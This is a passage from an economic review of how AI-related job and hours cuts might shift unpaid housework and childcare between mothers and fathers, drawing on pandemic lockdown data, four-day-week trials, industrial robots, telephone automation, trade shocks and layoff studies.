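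Relative earnings did not explain the pattern either. Mothers who had earned more than their partners still did about an hour more childcare and 0.4 hours more housework a day than fathers who had earned more than theirs. If couples had simply divided the work to protect the larger wage, these mothers would have done no more than these fathers.

Andrew and colleagues suggest that gender norms may be responsible, but they cannot rule out that mothers were better at the domestic work. They also had no record of how much childcare each parent did before the lockdown, so some of the 1.5-hour difference may have existed before the parent stopped working. Their strongest evidence that mothers took on more of the new work is home schooling, which hardly existed before the lockdown. Mothers who had stopped paid work did half an hour more of it a day than fathers who had stopped.

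### Equal sharing when only the father stopped work

An earlier result from the same survey was more hopeful. The Nuffield Foundation's *Parents, especially mothers, are paying a heavy price for lockdown* reports that couples shared housework and childcare fairly equally when the father had lost his job and the mother had kept hers. When the mother had stopped paid work and the father had not, she did twice as much as he did, according to *Working from home*, a briefing by the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute.

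These findings compare husbands with their own wives, while the later study compares men and women in the same position in different families. Both results can be true because mothers who kept their jobs did about as much childcare as fathers who had stopped working. Lucy Kraftman, one of the researchers, said in Nursery World's *Coronavirus: bulk of childcare and household chores fall to mothers in lockdown* that these mothers were also doing about five hours of paid work a day. When the father was unemployed and the mother was working, the couple therefore shared domestic work about equally, but the mother did more work in total.

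When a father stopped work, he and his partner did about the same amount of childcare, but when a mother stopped, she did about 2.3 hours a day more than her partner. Mothers who stopped did 1.5 hours more than fathers who stopped, who did about as much as working mothers. Among parents whose partner had stopped work, mothers did 0.8 hours more than fathers. The difference between mothers and fathers was probably larger before adjusting for earlier jobs and habits.

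Sevilla and Smith (2020), in *Childcare during a global pandemic*, found the same asymmetry in another British survey that month, which let them compare the same couples before and during the lockdown. Families with children aged 12 or under were doing 49 extra hours of childcare a week, and women did 63% of them. Women did a lot of childcare whether or not they were working, while men did much more when they were not working, taking on an equal or larger share. Because so many fathers were at home, the gap between mothers' and fathers' shares of childcare narrowed slightly, from 30.6 to 27.2 percentage points.

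This resembles the German layoff studies, in which fathers' childcare rose sharply after a job loss and mothers' hardly changed. An unequal division of childcare after a mother's layoff may therefore mostly predate the layoff.

### Did fathers keep up the extra work?

Past recessions give little reason to expect a lasting change in how couples share unpaid work. Berik and Kongar cite research on the 1991 recession, when American fathers did more childcare while jobs were scarce and less once employment recovered. In 2020, couples shared housework more equally early in the pandemic, but this change had disappeared by November, according to the Council on Contemporary Families' *Pandemic Influences on Gender Inequality in Unpaid Work*. Schools and nurseries were often still closed, and mothers rearranged their days around the children more than fathers did. Parents justified this by pointing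 to mothers' lower pay and to expectations about what men and women should do.

A minority of fathers kept up the change. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly dads are picking up the slack post-pandemic* (2023) describes a survey of 1,000 married parents between April 2020 and October 2022. Of the fathers who had increased their childcare in the pandemic, 20% kept it up after going back to work, and 25% continued to do more housework. The article presents this as progress, but about four in five of these fathers went back to doing less childcare. Similarly, in the longer study of 421 fathers described earlier, men who moved into full employment in those years reduced their routine care.

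Axios' *College-educated fathers are stepping it up at home* (2026) reports Ariel Binder's comparison of 2017–19 with 2022–24. In the later period, college-educated fathers with a partner and young children did six fewer hours of paid work a week and over four more hours of childcare and housework. They put about two thirds of the lost paid time into unpaid work, compared with a quarter for fathers in Berik and Kongar's study.

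The American Institute for Boys and Men, where Binder is a research fellow, calculates that remote work and the kinds of jobs men hold explain little of the change, even though these fathers worked from home on 37% of days after the pandemic, up from 11%. It suggests that fathers may now value time at home more. If so, these fathers chose to work less, while men in 2007–09 often had no choice, and only the men in 2007–09 resemble people who lose jobs to AI. Binder also compared different fathers in the two periods, so the figures cannot show whether those who did more in the lockdown are the ones doing more now.

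### What would be different with AI

The 2020 lockdown closed schools, which an AI layoff would not do. In the English data, mothers who had stopped work did 1.5 more hours of childcare on a weekday than fathers who had stopped work, and 0.7 of those hours fell between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m., when the children would normally have been in class. Without those hours, the difference is about 0.8 hours of childcare and 1.2 hours of housework. Even that is probably too high an estimate for an AI layoff, because families at home all day need more meals and cleaning, and parents who did two tasks at once recorded the same hour twice. The lockdown also took away most of the babysitters, cleaners and restaurants that households would normally pay for, while a parent laid off because of AI could still use such services if she thought them worth the money.

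Furlough in Britain differed from an ordinary layoff because many furloughed parents had a choice about it. The government paid up to 80% of the wages of employees who stopped work but nothing to those who only cut their hours, so a couple with children at home had a strong reason to have one parent stop completely. Mothers chose furlough more often than fathers, which explains most of the difference in their furlough rates. Parents who chose furlough did so to look after their children. A clerk who loses her job to payroll software does not choose to be at home, so her childcare may rise by less than that of a mother who stopped work to do it.

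But furlough also left people with little need to save money by doing more at home, because they kept most of their pay and expected to return to the same job. A clerk displaced by AI loses more income and may be out of work for longer. The lockdown could therefore have changed housework either more or less than AI would. Because furlough subsidised stopping work completely, 2020 is also a poor test of shorter working weeks, which some employers may choose instead of layoffs.

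The pandemic recession was unusually short for women too. By the first half of 2022, a larger share of American women aged 25 to 54 had jobs than in the first half of 2019. Restaurants reopened and hired again, but an employer that has automated its invoicing has no reason to rehire the clerks who did it. Many couples in 2020 treated their new division of work as temporary, but a couple who expect the wife's old occupation to keep shrinking have more reason to settle into a new one.

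## What if AI cuts hours instead of jobs?

An employer that needs less payroll work can shorten the working week instead of dismissing a clerk. Baker (2026) argues in *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang* that even an enormous rise in productivity need not cause mass job losses, because people could work shorter weeks and years. But so far AI has not measurably shortened paid hours. When governments have cut the working week, people have taken most of the extra time as leisure, so a shorter week for everyone at full pay would probably change the gap between women's and men's unpaid work very little. The gap would widen if employers cut hours and pay mainly in jobs that women hold.

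### Time saved at work

American workers report that AI saves them an average of 1.4% to 2.2% of their working hours, or 30 to 45 minutes in a 35-hour week, according to surveys cited by Meng and Chen (2026) in *How Much Labour Displacement*. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 20,275 American workers online in the summer of 2026 and found the savings very unevenly spread. A third of workers said AI saved them at least an hour a week, and the 9% who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the time saved.

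Men were more likely than women to save at least an hour a week with AI (38% against 27%). This seems to be mainly because more men use AI at work. In Suh and Oh's *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a survey of 5,512 South Korean workers, men were about 7 percentage points more likely to use generative AI for work than comparable women. Among users, men and women saved about the same share of their time.

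When AI saves workers time, they do not necessarily get more time at home. The Korean workers who had used AI in the previous week said it had cut their working time by 3.8%, but those who saved more time did not produce more. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the saved time as breaks during the working day. Someone who works from home could use a break to do the laundry, but the survey did not cover housework.

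Danish workers gave a different account in a survey of 25,000 people in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including office clerks and customer support staff (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*). Among those who used chatbots, 85% said they put the time saved into other job tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure.

The researchers then linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. By the end of 2024, using AI had made no difference to recorded hours, and the estimates rule out an average change of more than 2%. If Danish users had saved as much time as the Korean users and cut their paid hours by the same amount, the study would have detected it. But the records end before AI agents came into wide use, and they may miss employees who finish early without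 reporting it.

### Longer hours in exposed jobs

More recent American data suggest that hours have risen slightly in jobs exposed to AI. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025, updated November 2026), Dominski, Boes and Lee compared the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2023. They scored each occupation by how much more of its work AI could do by the end of that period, then compared occupations one standard deviation apart, which is roughly the gap between the average office job and the average computer job.

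For each such step up in exposure, average weekly hours rose by about 12 minutes relative to other occupations. The share of people working part time fell by 0.74 percentage points, although it rose by 0.67 points across all occupations. Most of the change came from a shift in who held the jobs, not from individuals working longer hours. Fewer were young people without degrees, and more were full-time graduates in their thirties and forties.

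Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, also link exposure to AI with longer hours and less leisure, using American time diaries from 2004 to 2023. The link strengthened after ChatGPT's release. They argue that AI makes an hour of work more valuable and workers easier to monitor, so employers want longer days, especially where workers have little bargaining power. But the diaries record different people every year, so a change in who holds exposed jobs could produce the same pattern. They also cover only about a year after the release.

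Employers may also respond to faster work by asking for more of it. Lazer and colleagues found that 66% of workers in workplaces where almost everyone used AI said their employer had expected more from them since AI became available, compared with 25% in workplaces where only a few people used it.

Software companies' figures conflict on whether AI shortens the working day. In a monday.com survey reported in Ingham's *AI has cut daily working time* (2026), 43% of British directors said it had. Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) describes an analysis of 9,140 office workers by the monitoring firm ActivTrak, in which AI users had longer workdays. Directors' impressions and the time between the start and end of a workday are both poor measures of paid hours.

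### Part-time work in clerical jobs

If employers were cutting clerks' hours against their wishes, more clerks would be working part time involuntarily. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people in this group if they want full-time work but their employer has cut their hours or they cannot find a full-time job. In 2025, the group included 381,000 of the 15.9 million people at work in office and administrative support, or 2.4%, compared with 3.1% of all workers. The share was lower among women in these jobs (2.0%) than among men (3.3%).

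The national number of involuntary part-time workers reached 4.9 million in January 2026, 410,000 more than a year earlier, according to *Number of involuntary part-time workers decreased by 453,000 in January 2026* (2026). But the San Francisco Fed's *Signs of Cyclical Weakness in Part-Time Employment?* finds that involuntary part-time work since the pandemic has closely followed its usual relationship with unemployment, which gives no sign of a separate effect of AI. The official figures would miss small cuts, however, because anyone who works at least 35 hours a week counts as full time. A clerk whose week falls from 40 hours to 36 would still be counted that way.

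Many more women in office jobs, about 2 million or more than one in six, usually work part time for what statisticians call noneconomic reasons, which include looking after children. If AI leads employers to replace part-time jobs with fewer full-time ones, a mother who wants 20 hours a week may have to choose between 40 hours and none. The falling part-time share in exposed occupations is consistent with this, although Dominski and colleagues do not report separate results for mothers.

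### What people did when the law cut their hours

AI has not yet freed enough time to show how people would use a shorter week, but earlier reforms provide some evidence. *Aggregate Impacts of a Gift of Time* (Lee, Kawaguchi and Hamermesh, 2012) examines Japan around 1990 and South Korea in the early 2000s, when the governments cut the standard working week, which made overtime more expensive for employers. Average hours of paid work fell in both countries. The paper compares time diaries from before and after the reforms and finds that, on average, people spent all the freed time on leisure and personal care and did no more housework.

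A comparison of national averages can pick up other changes in the same years. In a second study, *A Gift of Time*, Kawaguchi, Lee and Hamermesh (2012) estimated how likely each person was to be affected by the reform and related that to how they spent their time. Japanese workers again took the freed time as leisure, while Korean workers did somewhat more housework. When one spouse's paid hours fell, the other's unpaid work hardly changed.

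Americans in the 2007–09 recession, by contrast, put about 35% of their lost paid hours into unpaid care work. Income probably explains much of the difference. Workers whose standard week gets shorter keep their jobs and most or all of their pay, so they have less reason to stop buying services. Gender norms may also matter. Young Korean fathers, for example, do almost the same amount of housework and care whether or not their wives have jobs.

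*Worktime Regulations and Spousal Labor Supply*, by Goux, Maurin and Petrongolo, examines how France's shortening of the working week in the late 1990s affected couples. The reform reduced some employees' hours without directly changing their spouses', so the researchers could see how the spouses responded. Employees covered by the reform worked about two hours less a week for the same earnings. When a wife's week became shorter, her husband cut his own work by about half an hour. His usual schedule stayed the same, so the cut must have come from irregular hours such as overtime. When a husband's week became shorter, his wife's hours hardly changed.

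The husbands' response is the reverse of the added-worker effect. Their households had no lost pay to replace, and the husbands seem to have wanted free time with their wives. Goux and colleagues suggest that wives responded less because they had less freedom to rearrange their weeks. The study measured paid work, so it does not show whether the husbands spent their extra half hour on housework or leisure.

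### Four-day week trials

In a British trial of the four-day week, 2,900 workers at 61 companies worked 80% of their usual hours for six months at full pay and agreed to produce as much as before, according to the World Economic Forum's *A 4 Day Work Week Could Help Close the Gender Gap*. Men's childcare time rose by 27% and women's by 13%, based on time diaries described by ABC 17 News.

Despite these percentages, the gap in hours may not have narrowed. If women began with 20 hours of childcare a week and men with 10, women added 2.6 hours and men 2.7, so the gap stayed at about 10 hours. It would have narrowed noticeably only if men had already been doing well over half as much childcare as women.

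According to Rutgers University, men in a second trial, which covered 33 companies in six countries in 2022, reported spending 22% more time on childcare and 23% more on housework, while women spent less time on both. Those changes would narrow the gap between men and women whatever their starting hours. But most of the men and women in the trial were presumably not couples, so the men's extra work cannot explain why the women did less. It is also odd that a free day would reduce women's housework. Chance, or changes in how people reported their time, could account for the drop.

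The companies in both trials chose to take part, so a shorter week was probably easier to arrange there than at other companies. Only 1,238 of the 2,900 British workers completed the final survey. Workers who liked the shorter week may have been more willing to answer, and so may fathers who were proud of how they had used the time.

Still, the trials tested a full day off, which the French reform did not. A free Friday may be more useful for childcare than an extra 24 minutes a day, especially for a father who could not otherwise collect his child from school. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, and Bill Gates have said that AI could bring a working week of two or three days. Schawbel (2026), who has studied the four-day week for years, argues in *AI will not give you Fridays off* that the data do not support this claim.

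### Who loses the hours, and who loses the pay

Suppose AI removes 15 hours of paid work a week from Anna and Mark's household. It could do so in three ways:

- Both employers introduce a four-day week at full pay, so Anna works 7 hours less and Mark 8 hours less.
- Anna's employer alone cuts her week from 35 hours to 20 and cuts her pay in proportion.
- Her employer makes the same cut, but the government replaces part of her lost pay. This is subsidised short-time work, of which Germany's Kurzarbeit is the best-known example.

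The estimates below assume that the subsidy replaces 60% of lost pay, the same rate as basic German unemployment insurance. They also use Gough and Killewald's finding that a wife's unemployment widened the gap in housework by about 8 hours a week and a husband's narrowed it by about 4.5. The calculation scales each change by the share of working hours lost. If a wife lost 15 of her 35 hours, for example, the gap would widen by 8 × 15/35, or 3.4 hours. Anna and Mark start with a gap of 8 hours.

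| | Anna's paid hours | Mark's paid hours | Weekly income | Anna's share of income | Unpaid work gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 35 | 40 | $1,820 | 38% | 8.0 |
| Four-day week for both, full pay | 28 | 32 | $1,820 | 38% | 8.0 to 8.7 |
| Anna's hours and pay cut | 20 | 40 | $1,520 | 26% | about 11.4 |
| Anna on subsidised short-time work | 20 | 40 | $1,700 | 34% | 8.0 to 11.4 |
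| Anna loses her job, before benefits | 0 | 40 | $1,120 | 0% | about 16.0 |

For the four-day week, the lower figure assumes that neither partner does more housework, as in Japan. The higher one assumes that both respond like unemployed Americans, which probably overstates the increase for a couple that has lost no money. Even then, the gap widens by only 0.7 hours because Mark has more free time too.

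The unsubsidised cut widens the gap much more because only Anna has extra free time and she earns a smaller share of the couple's income. At the Australian rate of 9.5 minutes of housework per lost paid hour, the gap would be about 10.4 hours instead of 11.4. Her income might also fall by more than the table shows. Markowitz (2025) reports in *Part-Time Workers Are Paid Less, Have Less Access to Benefits* that part-timers in the United States tend to receive lower pay and fewer benefits than full-timers, that they make up more than a fifth of workers, and that most of them are women.

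These figures are rough because they assume that losing 40% of a job's hours has 40% of the effect of losing the job, and they leave out childcare. A mother whose employer cuts her morning hours is free while her child is at school, so she may do more cleaning but little more childcare.

How much a subsidy would help depends on whether people do more housework because they have more time or because they have less money. In Foster and Stratton's Australian study, the effect of a dismissal on housework disappeared when they held paid hours constant. This seems to point to time, but people who lose hours usually lose pay as well, so holding hours constant also removes much of the effect of lower pay. The Japanese reform separates the two better, and there extra time alone did not increase housework. If that applied to Anna, replacing her pay would prevent much of the increase in her housework.

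It would also matter whose employer used the scheme. If Mark went on short-time work for the same 15 hours, the gap would narrow from 8 hours to about 6.3, by the American estimates. But short-time work is mainly a way to keep staff through a temporary slump. If software has permanently taken over Anna's invoices, a subsidy may only delay her layoff or a lasting cut in pay.

### Paying people to stop completely

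The British government's furlough scheme of spring 2020 paid up to 80% of wages, but only to employees who stopped work completely. If Anna and Mark had needed someone at home for about 35 hours a week because their child's school had closed, this rule would have made it very expensive for them to share that time.

| Choice | Weekly income under the 2020 rule | If the scheme also covered reduced hours |
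|---|---|---|
| Anna stops work | $1,680 | $1,680 |
| Mark stops work | $1,596 | $1,596 |
| Both work half their hours | $910 | $1,638 |

Splitting the time equally would cost Anna and Mark $770 a week compared with Anna stopping work. They would lose least if the lower earner stopped, and in most couples that is the woman. If the scheme had covered reduced hours at the same rate, sharing would have cost them only $42 a week.

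## What did earlier automation and trade shocks do to women's work and families?

AI may permanently shrink whole occupations, as dial telephones, industrial robots and Chinese imports did. After each of these shocks, some women did less paid work or earned less for years. There is much less evidence on their unpaid work. Only one of the main studies uses time diaries, and it covers childcare but not housework.

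### Telephone operators and secretaries

In 1920, connecting calls by hand at a telephone exchange was one of the most common jobs for American women, and nearly all the operators were young, white and American-born. Over the next two decades, exchanges serving more than half of the network switched to dial equipment, which let callers make their own connections. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compared cities that switched at different times with cities that had not switched by 1940. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50% to 80% as soon as the equipment arrived.

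Losing these jobs was similar in scale to losing a whole clerical occupation today. Operators held about 2% of American women's jobs in the 1920s, according to an earlier version of the paper (Feigenbaum and Gross 2020). In 2017, office clerks made up 1.9% of all American workers and customer service representatives 1.7%.

Feigenbaum and Gross traced women from one census to the next, ten years later, using records from a genealogy website to follow those who changed their names when they married. They matched each operator with working women from her neighbourhood who were similar in age, marital status and number of children. Ten years later, operators were 25 percentage points more likely than their matched neighbours to be operators in cities that kept manual exchanges, and 16 points more likely in cities that switched to dial. The switch therefore pushed about 9 in every 100 operators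 out of the occupation.

Ten years later, operators over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working than operators of the same age in other cities. The drop was smaller and less certain among younger operators. Those who kept working, whatever their age, were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. The US Women's Bureau surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, the telephone company had rehired 18 of them and 33 had found work elsewhere, often in shops or offices. Many had been unemployed in between and now earned less.

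Feigenbaum and Gross also checked whether operators had married or had children, because running a home was a common alternative to a job. Single operators over 25 were 3 to 6 percentage points more likely to marry in cities that switched, but this result is borderline. There was no clear effect on births. The women who left paid work probably did more at home, but the study did not measure housework or care, so we don't know how much more.

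Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. Their employment rate did not change. Among those with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work by 0.8. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Young women's wages did not clearly fall, though the estimates cannot rule out a drop of 10%. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and in places hit hard by the Great Depression.

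AI has so far had nearly the opposite effect. Employers are hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs and keeping their experienced staff. The telephone case suggests that most young women who cannot find office work will find other jobs. But secretarial jobs, which took in many would-be operators, are now among the most exposed to AI, so young women would have to look in other fields, such as health care.

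Computers later took over much of secretaries' typing and filing, which makes them a closer precedent for AI than the dial telephone. Their effect on families is harder to isolate, because offices adopted computers gradually and for many purposes, whereas a city's telephone exchange switched over on a single day. In research summarised by Feigenbaum and Gross, workers in occupations that technology shrank generally lost earnings and employment, and younger or less skilled workers lost most. These findings do not show what the workers did at home.

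### Robots and parents' time

Industrial robots mainly replaced heavy, routine factory work done by men, so they lowered men's wages relative to women's. If robots cut Mark's wage from $28 to $20 an hour while Anna still earns $20, an hour of his time at home no longer costs the couple $8 more in lost pay than an hour of hers. Standard economic theory predicts that Anna will do more paid work and Mark will do more at home. The couple's loss of income also gives Anna a reason to do more paid work, which economists call the added-worker effect.

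Costanzo (2026), in *Industrial Automation and Intra-Household Labor Supply*, found the opposite among American parents. The study links the American Time Use Survey to the spread of robots in each local labour market. It covers couples with a child aged 10 or under and at least one partner in work. The measure of exposure is:

robots(c,t) = Σ over industries s of [share of area c's 1990 jobs in s] × [robots per 1,000 workers in s in year t]

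If 10% of an area's workers made cars in 1990, and the car industry now has 50 robots per 1,000 workers, car making adds 5 to the area's exposure. The formula uses the number of workers in 1990, so later job losses do not affect exposure.

Local conditions such as strong unions could lead firms to buy robots and also affect how families spend their time. Costanzo therefore used only the part of the growth in American robots that was predictable from robot adoption in the same industries in five European countries. The estimates compare each area with itself over time, after removing changes common to the whole state.

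The table shows the change in minutes per day for each additional robot per 1,000 workers.

| Parents | Paid work | Childcare | Leisure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women whose partner has a job | −15.4 | +5.6 | +7.2 |
| Women in two-earner couples | −15.3 | +8.5 | +10.7 |
| Men whose partner has a job | +13.9 | +0.2 | −4.0 |
| Men in two-earner couples | +18.0 | −0.8 | −11.9 |

Women in two-earner couples did about 1.8 hours less paid work a week and an hour more childcare. Men did more paid work, and their childcare did not measurably change. Over three years, each additional robot per 1,000 workers also lowered men's hourly wages by about 6% and narrowed the pay gap between men and women. The drop in men's wages was much smaller over seven years.

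The study does not report housework, but its other figures make a large increase unlikely. Women in two-earner couples did 15 fewer minutes of paid work a day and spent 19 more minutes on childcare and leisure combined, so their time on everything else, including housework and sleep, must have fallen by about 4 minutes in total. Leisure rose more than childcare, so less than half of the change was a move into unpaid work.

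The childcare estimates are less reliable than those for paid work. When Costanzo accounted for Chinese imports, which affected many of the same places, the increase in women's childcare became smaller and statistically insignificant. But the estimates for paid work are surprisingly large. Areas typically differ in exposure by about four robots per 1,000 workers, which would imply an hour less paid work a day for women, nearly half of the 132 minutes a day that women in the sample averaged.

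### Can a breadwinner norm explain the result?

Costanzo attributes the result to a norm that a husband should earn more than his wife. When robots reduce his pay, she comes closer to overtaking him, and the couple avoids this by having her work less and him work more. Costanzo builds the norm into a model of the household as a tax on the wife's earnings, which rises with her share s of the couple's combined hourly wage:

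value of her wage = w × exp(−7.27 × s^4.19)

The two numbers are those that best fit the diaries. The table applies the formula to Anna and Mark, and adds a case in which Anna has to take a job at $17 an hour because of AI.

| | Anna's wage | Mark's wage | Anna's share | What her wage is worth to the couple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | $20 | $28 | 42% | $16.60 |
| Robots cut Mark's wage | $20 | $20 | 50% | $13.40 |
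| AI cuts Anna's wage | $17 | $28 | 38% | $15.00 |

When Mark's wage falls, Anna's is worth 19% less to the couple, although her employer still pays her $20. This gives her a reason to work less, while the family's lost income gives her a reason to work more. When AI lowers Anna's own wage by 15%, its value to the couple falls by only about 10%, because she is now further from earning as much as Mark. In this model, the norm slightly softens the effect of AI on her paid work. Standard theory and the breadwinner norm therefore lead to different predictions about the robots, but both give Anna less reason to do paid work if AI lowers her wage.

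Costanzo tested the explanation by comparing areas with high and low membership in conservative churches, such as the Southern Baptists and the Mormons. In two-earner couples, one more robot per 1,000 workers reduced women's paid work by about 40 minutes a day in the more conservative areas and 14 minutes elsewhere. The difference is only marginally significant, and the areas may differ in other ways, such as the jobs available to women. Men's response was about the same in both types of area. Among people without a partner, robots had no clear effect on paid work, which counts against the idea that there was simply less work available for women.

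The model explains only a small part of the change in the diaries. Costanzo simulated three additional robots per 1,000 workers as a 4% wage cut for the lowest-paid third of men. This widened the gap between men's and women's paid work by 0.4% of their time, or a few minutes a day. The diary estimates for the same number of robots imply the gap would widen by about an hour and a half. Costanzo notes that adding a rise in women's wages would increase the simulated effect, but the effect would have to be many times larger to match the diary estimates. A breadwinner norm may well exist, but either it works differently than the model assumes or the diary estimates are too high.

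Robots also seem to affect whether couples form and stay together. Costanzo reports that Anelli, Giuntella and Stella found in 2021 that American areas with more robots had fewer marriages, more unmarried couples and a higher risk of divorce. They attribute this to men's weaker prospects, which made them less attractive as husbands. Matysiak, Bellani and Bogusz have also linked robots to birth rates in European regions.

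These changes could distort the diary results. If couples who shared work equally were more likely to separate, the remaining couples would look more traditional even if none of them had changed. To account for this, Costanzo gave more weight to the kinds of people who had become less likely to live with a partner, and the estimates hardly changed. Because AI threatens mainly women's clerical jobs, it is less likely than robots to reduce marriage by making men poorer.

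### Danish textile workers

Robots hit men's jobs harder than women's, but in the Danish textile industry men and women suffered the same loss at the same time, which makes it easier to see whether they responded differently. The European Union lifted its quotas on many Chinese textiles in 2002 and 2005, after China joined the World Trade Organization. *Globalization, Gender, and the Family* (Keller and Utar 2018) used official registers to follow 9,998 people who worked full time for Danish textile and clothing firms in 1999. Nearly half worked for firms that made products the quotas had protected. The study compared these workers with the others until 2009, using each person's earlier years as a baseline.

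The table shows the average yearly effect on earnings in 2002–09, as a percentage of the same people's earlier earnings. Earnings from the 1999 employer fall to zero when someone leaves the firm, so these earnings show how badly the imports affected workers. Earnings from any job show how well people recovered.

| Workers, by age in 1999 | 1999 employer: men | 1999 employer: women | Any job: men | Any job: women |
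|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −15% | −14% | +2% | −8% |
| 18 to 39 | −13% | −14% | +10% | −5% |
| 40 to 56 | −17% | −14% | −8% | −13% |

Men and women lost about the same amount of earnings at first. On average, men then made up the loss and women did not, because women spent more time unemployed and took lower-paid jobs. But men over 40 also had a lasting loss, of 8%, and the difference between them and women of the same age could be due to chance. The gap between men and women is clear only among younger workers, mainly because young men ended up earning more than they would have without the shock. Young women lost less than older women.

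Among single workers aged 18 to 39, exposed women also had more children. By 2009, they had had about 9 more births per 100 women than those in other textile firms, while exposed men had about 3 fewer per 100 than other men. Estimates for individual years are mostly imprecise, but the average gap between women and men is statistically significant. By 2008, the shock had increased women's parental leave by about 39 days more than men's. Exposed unmarried women became about 4 percentage points more likely to marry, and exposed women became less likely to divorce. The reduction in divorce did not depend on the husband's income, so women do not seem to have stayed married mainly for financial security.

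Keller and Utar then studied Denmark's whole private-sector workforce of 1.65 million people, using differences in Chinese import growth between industries. They again found similar initial losses for men and women, followed by lower earnings, more births and more marriages for women than for men.

The registers do not record housework or childcare hours. Parental leave is the nearest measure, but it would miss most of the extra unpaid work by women who were unemployed or had older children.

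### Age, norms or the cost of childcare?

Keller and Utar explain the difference between men and women by age and fertility. People who lose their jobs can start a new career, which demands training and long hours at first, or they can use the time to have a child. Men can postpone having children, but few women can conceive after their early forties. A woman in her late thirties who wants a child may have to choose between having one and starting a new career, and she gives up less pay by having a child after losing her job.

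The gap in births between exposed women and men was largest for people who were 36 or 37 in 1999, and so 39 or 40 when the quotas began to end. It was smaller for people two years older. Keller and Utar's explanation implies that the gap should rise and then fall with age, although only the estimates for ages 36 and 37 are statistically significant. In the wider workforce, births increased most after a trade shock among women with degrees, professional jobs or senior positions, which would have taken the most effort to replace.

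Gender norms could also lead women to turn to their families after losing a job, but they do not explain why births rose most just before fertility ends, because norms about motherhood apply as much at 30 as at 37. Norms do help explain what happened after the birth. Danish parents had 52 weeks of paid leave, of which 18 were for the mother, 2 for the father and 32 for the couple to divide. Mothers took most of the shared weeks, which biology did not require. Among exposed workers who married, had a child or took leave in 2002–09, men earned 13% more than they would have without the shock, and women 5% less. Keller and Utar's explanation predicts well when women had children, but it explains why children lowered only women's earnings by assuming that women do most of the baby care.

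Childcare costs do not seem to have been the main reason. They should have affected low-paid women most, because those women's wages would barely cover the bill, but the strongest response came from graduates and women in senior jobs, who could most easily afford childcare. Benefits also made up for the lost earnings, so neither men's nor women's total income fell. But births rose among machine operators, and Keller and Utar suggest that these women needed new skills because factory work was disappearing. Since all the women lived in one country, the study cannot show what would have happened where childcare costs more.

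Office clerks hurt by import competition had no more children than other clerks. This weakens the comparison with AI, and so does the fact that many clerical workers are too old to have more children. Textile workers over 40 are probably a better guide to what clerical workers may face. Women in that textile group lost more of their earnings than any other group, but not because they had babies.

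### Why did marriages fall in the United States?

Keller and Utar's results seem to contradict those of Autor, Dorn and Hanson, who found in 2019 that Chinese imports lowered marriage rates in the American regions hit hardest. Part of the explanation is that American manufacturing employed mostly men, and imports made young men there less attractive as husbands, whereas 56% of workers in the Danish textile sample were women. The Danish results for men agree with the American ones. Single men aged 18 to 39 who were exposed to import competition were 5 to 6 percentage points less likely than other men to have married by the middle of the decade.

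Benefits probably also affect how people respond to losing a job, which frees time to start a family but reduces income. In Denmark, benefits replaced the lost income, so the main remaining effect was more free time. Keller and Utar suggest that in the United States, where such support is weaker, the loss of income had the larger effect. If so, an American clerk who lost her job to AI would be less likely than a Danish one to use the time to have a baby, and more likely to take whatever paid work she could find.

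The studies also measure different things. Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared regions, so their results include women who kept their jobs but could not find a husband with steady work. Keller and Utar compared people in the same industry, some of whom worked for firms that imports threatened.

Costanzo's time-diary data provide some evidence on how American parents used their time as Chinese imports grew. In two-earner couples, a rise of one percentage point in China's share of the American market reduced men's paid work by about 51 minutes a day and women's by about 29. Women did about 21 minutes more childcare a day, while men's childcare did not clearly change. Women's childcare rose by about 43 seconds for each minute of paid work they lost, much more than the German studies found for mothers after a layoff.

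The result for women is more robust than the result for men. An earlier version, *Automation, import competition, and intra-household labor supply* (Costanzo, 2025), measured the level of imports instead of their growth since 1991. Women again did less paid work and more childcare, but men did more paid work instead of less.

Costanzo also looked at imports that competed with industries employing many women, which is the closest parallel to AI replacing clerical work. Costanzo estimates that for each percentage point of this import competition, husbands did about 277 minutes less paid work a day and had more leisure. The 277-minute figure cannot be literally true, because the average man in the sample did only 262 minutes of paid work a day.

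## Does a wife's job loss have longer consequences than a husband's?

It does in Germany, but not everywhere. German women who lose their jobs do worse for at least ten years than men laid off from similar jobs. Danish women also do worse at first but catch up within four years. In the United States, mothers of babies lose the most, while mothers of school-age children recover well. These differences matter for unpaid work because people tend to keep doing extra housework for as long as they have fewer paid hours. There is much less evidence that the extra unpaid work itself keeps women out of good jobs.

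### Earnings after a layoff

Three studies use official records to compare people who lost jobs in large layoffs with similar people who did not. *The Gender Gap in Earnings Losses After Job Displacement* (Illing, Schmieder and Trenkle, 2024) covers 80,655 married Germans whose workplaces closed or cut more than 30% of their staff in a year between 2002 and 2012. *Gender Gaps from Labor Market Shocks* (Ivandic and Lassen, 2023) covers closures of Danish factories between 1995 and 2006. *Recovering from Displacement* (Mai and Horn, 2026) covers 79,000 married or partnered Americans who left firms that cut at least 30% of their staff between 2007 and 2017. The table shows how much of their earlier earnings people lost.

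| Workers and period | Men | Women | Gap in later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, first four years | 26% | 24% | Close to zero |
| Germany, first four years, women weighted to resemble the men | 26% | 35% | Grows from about 5 points to 15 over five years |
| Denmark, first year | 20% | 28% | Closes by the fourth year |
| United States, average over five years | 11% | 11% | No clear gap |

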